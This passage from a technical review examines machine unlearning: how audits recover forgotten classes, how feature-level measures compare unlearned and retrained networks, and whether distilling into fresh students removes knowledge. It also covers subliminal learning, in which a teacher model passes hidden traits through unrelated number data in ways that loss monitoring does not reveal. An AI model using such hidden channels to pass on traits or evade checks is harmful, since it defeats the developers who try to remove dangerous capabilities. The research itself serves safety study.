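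The way the auditor draws the random numbers can matter just as much. For a Bad Teacher network that had forgotten horses, ordinary normal samples restored 98.6% of the class. Setting the negative numbers to zero restored 88.2%, and making them positive restored 0.1%. The audit may also not avoid real data entirely, because Dehghani and colleagues use a held-out validation set to choose when to stop training the last layer. If that set contains real pictures, the reported recovery is somewhat higher than an auditor with no data could expect.

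### An old trace or a new one

The excess recovery in Bad Teacher has two possible sources. The features that set horses apart in the original network may have survived unlearning, as in the simplified example where the last layer cancels an intact rocket detector. Or unlearning itself may have given the horse pictures similar features, since that is an easy way to produce the same flat output for every forgotten picture, as Bad Teacher's loss requires.

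In Dehghani and colleagues' plot of the features, the forgotten horses form a tight group, which fits both explanations. After the audit, the CIFAR-100 networks recognised 97.1% of the forgotten class, compared with 79.6% for the original networks. Unlearning may have made the class easier to distinguish, but a last layer that predicts the class too readily would also raise the figure.

To separate the two, an auditor could take a network retrained without horse pictures, apply Bad Teacher's loss to horse pictures, and run the prototype attack before and after. If recovery rose sharply, the loss would be creating the group. A better loss might then fix much of the problem without new starting weights, and SCRUB's CIFAR-10 result suggests this is possible. Neither outcome meets the goal of deletion, because retraining alone produces no such group.

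### Comparing features record by record

The class audits do not apply when the forget set is a random selection of records, because there is no forgotten class to restore. *RULER* instead compares features in the second-to-last layer. Its main experiments use a small network on ten datasets of tabular records, such as incomes and medical measurements, with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The measure $M_2$ needs a retrained network. For a record $x$, let $c(x)$ be the cosine similarity between its features in the unlearned network and in the retrained one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With $F$ for the forget set and $R$ for the retain set,

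$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in F} c(x) - \operatorname*{median}_{x \in R} c(x)$$

A value of zero would mean that unlearning had brought forgotten records as close to their positions in the retrained network as retained records are to theirs. Both networks must start from the same random weights, or their features are not comparable.

The other measure, $M_4$, doesn't need a retrained network. Inside the unlearned network, it measures how similar each forgotten record is to its nearest retained record, then ranks that similarity among the same similarities for retained records. If forgotten records blend in with retained ones, their average rank should be about 0.50.

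Four methods, including SCRUB, passed the usual output tests on average. A simple membership attack was right close to 50% of the time, and the models kept their accuracy. But $M_2$ was negative for all four methods at all three forget-set sizes, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 conditions. For SCRUB, $M_2$ was between −0.0012 and −0.0021.

These differences are tiny, and some may arise because $M_2$ subtracts a median from a mean. If most records have a similarity of 0.999 and a few have 0.98, the mean is below the median, so $M_2$ would be negative even if the forgotten and retained records had the same distribution. When *RULER* uses the mean for both sets, only 3 of the 12 conditions remain significant and 5 change sign.

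As a check, *RULER* applies $M_2$ to pairs of retrained networks and finds values centred near zero. The check helps, but those networks start from different random weights, so their similarities may be skewed differently. Training in small batches, as is normal, also turned SCRUB's value positive (0.0064).

$M_2$ was significantly negative for Bad Teacher at every forget-set size, from −0.0031 to −0.0048, but this is weak evidence about the method of Chundawat and colleagues because *RULER* tests a simplified version with no competent teacher. In that version, the student copies the random teacher on retained records as well, while true labels are supposed to preserve its accuracy. This pulls the student's outputs on retained records towards random ones, which the original method never does.

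$M_4$ gives a more striking result for SCRUB on images. Before unlearning, the pictures to be forgotten ranked close to 0.50 in a ResNet-18 on three datasets. After SCRUB, they ranked between 0.11 and 0.37, meaning they had moved unusually far from the retained pictures. The original network did not set them apart, so unlearning must have caused the separation.

In another test, a network learned to classify faces by gender and then had to forget every photograph of certain people. With 1% of the data to forget, SCRUB lowered the rank from 0.94 to 0.24, well below the supposed ideal of 0.50. That ideal is uncertain, because retrained networks on the tabular datasets differed from 0.50 about as much as unlearned ones did. A rank therefore means little without a retrained network for comparison.

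### Why equal outputs can come apart

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, explain mathematically why a small change to the last layer can expose differences that outputs hide. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained network give identical scores for every picture, and somebody updates the last layer of each on picture $x_i$. The scores for another picture $x_j$ then change by

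$$\Delta f(x_j) = -\eta\, g_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for a picture and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Because the networks' outputs agree, $g_i is the same in both, but the product $\phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)$, which measures how strongly the two pictures share features, can differ. If it is 8 for two pictures of rockets in the unlearned network and 2 in the retrained one, training on the first picture changes the scores for the second four times as much in the unlearned network. The outputs will still agree after every such update only if the products match for all pairs of pictures.

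To test whether this happens in practice, Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. They compared groups of 20 networks because even two retrained networks learn somewhat different features. Here, a feature is a pattern of responses across pictures that recurs in separately trained networks. The mismatch score rises when strong features in one group, retrained or unlearned, have no close counterpart in the other.

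They then trained a new last layer on the retained pictures and half of the forgotten ones. Methods with a larger mismatch mostly ended up further from the retrained network in accuracy on the forget set, sometimes above it and sometimes below. For SalUn, which changes selected weights, they also directly restored missing features and removed extra ones, and its behaviour moved towards the retrained network's. This makes it more likely that the mismatch causes the difference.

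Dolgova and colleagues did not test Bad Teacher or SCRUB. The closest method to SCRUB in their study was NegGrad+, which raises the error on forgotten pictures while training on retained ones, but has no teacher. They did test Local Teacher Distillation, which takes its targets for the forget set from a small network trained on similar retained pictures. Like the retrained network, the network unlearned this way recognised none of the forgotten classes. However, when they trained a new last layer to identify flowers, the unlearned network reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the retrained network and 89.7% for the original. Unlearning had left the network without some features that retraining would have kept or learned.

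Deletion can even require features that the original network never had. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a small model with two ways to predict a label. One is a simple cue that works for all the data. The other is the product of two signs, which gives the right label for the retained examples and the opposite label for the forgotten ones. They scale the signs so that the two groups cancel out, so a network trained on everything learns only the cue. Removing the forgotten group, however small it is, makes the product useful, and a retrained network relies on it far more than on the cue.

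In this model, training on random labels never reaches the balance between the two features that retraining produces, even with additional training on retained data. Gradient ascent reaches it, but can take almost as long as retraining. Dolgova and colleagues did not analyse distillation, but their example shows a problem for both Bad Teacher and SCRUB. The distillation terms that both methods use for the retain set train the student to reproduce the original model's outputs, which in this example depend only on the cue.

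## What a student can pick up from an unlearned teacher

The audits of image classifiers looked for traces in networks that had kept the original model's weights. A student with random weights starts with no such traces, so it can learn the forgotten subject only during distillation. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* says such a student relearns slowly because it "never built that structure in the first place".

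Information theory gives a precise version of the argument. Write $K$ for the knowledge to be removed, $X$ for the distillation text, $Y$ for the teacher's probabilities on that text and $\theta_S$ for the student's final weights. Training computes $\theta_S$ from $X$, $Y$ and random numbers that have nothing to do with $K$, so

$$I(K;\theta_S) \le I(K;X,Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger use to define the removal of a fact. The teacher's weights do not appear on the right-hand side. If they hold knowledge that never affects the teacher's predictions on this text, that knowledge cannot reach the student.

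The bound is loose for the language experiment because half of $X$ is Korean text. The argument for that experiment also depends on the loss, which rewards the student only for matching the teacher. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that this is enough.

The inequality gives no protection for UNDO, because the student also starts with part of the teacher's weights. With the settings for Gemma-2-2B, UNDO damages the unlearned model only by multiplying every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would restore the model, apart from rounding, so this step destroys almost no information and any lasting effect has to come from the training that follows.

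### Knowledge left in the teacher's predictions

In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned faster than the students of the other two teachers. Tuning the learning rate did not give RMU a result as good as MaxEnt's. With a lower rate, RMU scored 76% on addition and subtraction but still scored 23% on multiplication and division. With a higher rate, it scored 44% and 2.5%.

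Lee and colleagues conclude that the student's robustness can depend on how well the teacher forgets while keeping its other abilities. This is plausible, but one weak case cannot show that the remaining 6.8% caused the faster relearning. RMU also gives the student different targets than MaxEnt does on every multiplication problem RMU gets wrong.

An unlearned teacher's accuracy can understate how much a student can learn from it. Suppose the teacher answers "7 × 8 =" with a probability of 0.30 for 54 and 0.20 for 56. This counts as a wrong answer on a test, but the student trains on both probabilities and can learn that 56 is a good candidate. A better check would compare the probability of the right answer with those of similar wrong ones, over many problems. If right answers are no more probable than similar wrong ones on average, the student can learn little about multiplication from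 the teacher.

GradDiff creates the opposite problem by pushing the right answer far below the wrong ones, so an observer might identify 56 as the number with the lowest probability. The forward KL loss should pass on very little of this pattern, because its gradient depends on the difference between the two models' probabilities. Once the student gives 56 a probability of one in a million, the gradient is nearly the same whether the teacher's probability is one in ten million or one in a trillion. A loss that compared the raw scores of all tokens would pass on the difference.

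Zhong and colleagues tried a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent, which had lost much of its general ability. A student trained to copy all of this teacher's behaviour forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. A student that copied only the teacher's behaviour on the forget set did better, but not as well as one that copied DUET's prompted teacher. They used DUET's training procedure, in which the student begins with the original weights, so the result shows a risk of using damaged teachers but doesn't measure what a newly initialized student would learn.

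In a less successful preliminary experiment with Unlearn-and-Distill, its developers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a new student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, which they say filtering the data would have prevented. In a related test, they left the forget data out of the distillation text, and the student still did well on the forget data. They attribute this to the similar contexts of the two kinds of text. For example, a sentence about a bird looking for somewhere to land can lead the teacher to predict "tree" even if the story goes on to mention a roof.

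The same filtering worked for Korean, which shares little context with English, so the language experiment may be close to the best case for distillation. Dangerous biology is probably more like the tree stories, because ordinary biology has many contexts where a dangerous detail is a likely next word.

### Traits in unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, one of Lee's co-authors, reported this effect with another group in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design, the experimenters prompt a language model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers, and the student sometimes picks up the obsession. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o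 and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with that open model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before training and in 91.1% after training on the biased teacher's numbers. A control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers named the cat in 2.9% of answers, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the change.

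Cloud's group also built a small version with handwritten digits, which Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, reproduced:

1. Create a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning, and make a copy of it to serve as the student.
2. Train the teacher on MNIST, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.
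4. Test the student on real digits.

The student had never trained on a digit or a label, yet it classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Over 100 repetitions, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud's group proved a theorem about a single training step, and a simplified derivation shows the main idea. Let teacher and student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training change its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Write $J$ for the matrix that records how much each output on some input changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately $J\Delta$. One step of training on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

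$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta^\top \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change overall, whatever the input is. Suppose there are two weights and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta = (3, -1)$. The student's step is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it raises the second weight, which the teacher had lowered. But the dot product of $(1, 2)$ and $\Delta$ is still positive, at $3 - 2 = 1$. If the step $\Delta$ reduced the teacher's error on digits, the student's step will also reduce that error, or at worst leave it unchanged, as long as both steps are small.

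Real training takes many steps, which the theorem does not cover. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still helped with digit recognition on 78% of steps, though very weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between an update and the direction that would most improve it. When they removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but the distillation loss stayed almost the same throughout training, so a developer who monitored only that loss could not have told which student had learned to recognise digits.

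Choosing harmless distillation data does not prevent this transfer. Li and colleagues found that random noise transmitted more of the teacher's ability than real MNIST images did. In their language-model test, the student expressed the teacher's preference for cats in 90.8% of its answers after distillation on prompts asking for random numbers, and in 34.3% after distillation on medical questions.

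Larger abilities can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to count letters. They had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher's was 95.2%.

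A harder task was to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula and 92% for the teacher. The student reached 38% only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, as students do in UNDO, and it explained 0% when it trained on text the teacher wrote.

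### A student with different weights

The derivation fails for a student whose random starting weights differ from the teacher's. The two networks' outputs then differ mostly because of their starting weights, so the difference is no longer $J\Delta$. In the digit experiment by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy. A student with different starting weights reached 9.5%, and an untrained one scored 8.4%.

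A student with a different start could have useful features for digits and still score 9.5%. Training on the meaningless outputs never adjusts the weights that turn the inner layers' signals into digit scores. In this student, those weights are random, and nothing fits them to what the inner layers learn. Training a new last layer, as the audits of forgotten classes do, would show whether the student has useful features.

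Two experiments in which the teacher and student were language models from different families also found no transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transferred between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, and no student rose more than slightly above its starting rate.

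Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting weights. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and trained students under many settings on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward a target animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A few students gained far more, up to 61 points, but the strongest results often followed long training that damaged the student's language ability.

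When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less. The teacher's preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the comparisons of starting weights and pretraining data, students that started from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. Much of the transfer came directly through the probabilities of animal names, because the teacher gave its preferred animal's name a higher probability than an unbiased model would, even though the texts contained no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a loss based on the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer within one model dropped sharply. In a similar test from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, almost no transfer remained.

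Unlearn-and-Distill is open to the same leak, because its student copies the probability of every token in the vocabulary. MaxEnt flattens the teacher's predictions on Korean passages, but it doesn't directly train the teacher to change the small probabilities it gives Korean words in English text. A developer could leave Korean tokens out of the loss, but couldn't isolate multiplication this way, because it uses the same numerals as addition.

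*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile these results. Teacher and student need similar internal structures, so that when the student learns to match a shift in the teacher's outputs, it acquires the trait behind that shift. The two networks need to start out alike only if training on similar data would not give them those structures anyway. The students in Unlearn-and-Distill train on the same text as the original model, so they may develop some of the same structures.

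How much pretraining the student has had also matters. Tang and colleagues took copies of the Pythia models from different points in pretraining, which lasted 143,000 steps. With soft labels, a student taken after 2,000 steps acquired almost none of a late-pretraining teacher's preference for bears, while students from 4,000 steps onwards could acquire it. A randomly initialized student starts out unable to pick up such traits, but Unlearn-and-Distill trains it for as long as a full pretraining run, so it should be able to pick them up for most of that time. This is an inference, and it is uncertain because all of Tang and colleagues' students had learned from ordinary text first, and a preference for bears is much simpler than the ability to divide.

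For Korean, the relearning curves are better evidence than any of these analogies. They are consistent with the teacher passing on a little knowledge of Korean, but not enough to give the best students much of a head start in relearning it.

### What a shared start means for UNDO

UNDO's student is much closer to the conditions of the theorem. If $\theta_u$ stands for the unlearned teacher's weights and the damage adds no noise, the student starts at $(1-\alpha)\theta_u$, and the difference between teacher and student is

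$$\Delta = \alpha\,\theta_u$$

The first repair steps should therefore tend to move the student back towards the teacher's weights, including any that still store the forgotten subject. The overlap is guaranteed only for $\Delta$ as a whole. Weights that don't affect the teacher's predictions on the distillation text get no gradient, so the repair does not push them back towards the teacher's values. But if the stored ability and the change that hides it both affect those predictions, the repair could rebuild both.

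This too is an inference, and it relies on an approximation that holds only for small differences, so it should describe the Gemma experiment, where $\alpha$ was 0.25, better than the small experiments, where $\alpha$ was 0.6. Relearning did become slower as $\alpha$ rose, but that would also happen if heavier damage left less of the old ability for relearning to revive.

Using a different teacher could distinguish between the two explanations. A developer could first distil the unlearned model into a new network, then use that network to repair the damaged copy. The new network would make nearly the same predictions as the unlearned model, but its weights would be unrelated to the student's. If the copy then relearned more slowly than after the usual repair, the shared weights must have helped restore the ability. If it relearned at the same speed, the remaining problem would lie in the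 weights that survived the damage.

### Resistance from training on noise

The students may also resist relearning for a reason unrelated to missing knowledge. In the language experiment, a MaxEnt teacher's student trains on hundreds of millions of Korean tokens with an almost uniform target, whereas a model retrained on English has never seen Korean. This training in giving uninformative predictions on Korean text might make the student harder to teach the language.

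A researcher raised this possibility in an online discussion with the paper's authors. He was only about 60% confident that distilling an RMU teacher would differ little from filtering the text and distilling the original model, unless training on noise is better than skipping the text. If it is, developers could get the benefit without an unlearned teacher by applying GradDiff's reversed loss to harmful passages during pretraining.

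One author agreed that the unlearned model probably produces noise on harmful text, but guessed that its small changes to other predictions matter a great deal. The author added that the description might fit some unlearning methods better than others, and mentioned the RMU student's weakness in arithmetic. The writer of another reply recalled that unlearning during pretraining had harmed general ability, but could not name a source.

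Glarou and Jaggi's later experiments partly address that last objection, since suppression during pretraining hardly changed their models' general loss. It also slowed relearning far more than filtering did, so active suppression can add resistance beyond what leaving out the data provides. But Glarou and Jaggi added suppression to ordinary pretraining, not to distillation, so the size of any such effect in Lee and colleagues' students is unknown.

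In the oracle-matching experiment, however, the new student copied a retrained model's predictions for Korean, which reflected a lack of knowledge rather than deliberate noise, and it still relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. Noise is therefore not necessary for that level of resistance. It did not clearly add resistance either, since Lee and colleagues describe the best students of unlearned teachers as close to the retrained model, not as harder to teach. Noise could still have compensated for knowledge that leaked from an imperfect teacher.

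Four new students would separate these effects. All would start from the same random weights and train equally long on the same retained text.

| Teacher for the retained text | Training on forget-domain text |
|---|---|
| Original model | None |
| Original model | Equal probability for every token |
| Unlearned model | None |
| Unlearned model | The unlearned model's predictions, as in Unlearn-and-Distill |

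If the original model is the teacher, any extra resistance in the student that trains on uniform targets must come from the noise. If neither the original model's student nor the unlearned model's student trains on forget-domain text, any difference between them must come from the unlearned model's changed predictions on retained text. That would test the author's guess directly. The Korean and arithmetic datasets suit the experiment because their labels are perfect, but the tree stories would be a harder and more useful test because their retained text is known to leak.

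The relearning attack would have to continue well past the first few hundred steps, because a student trained on noise must first unlearn its uniform answers to Korean. This delays relearning even if the student has learned some Korean. Comparing how fast the students improve after they reach the same loss would help distinguish the delay from a real lack of knowledge.
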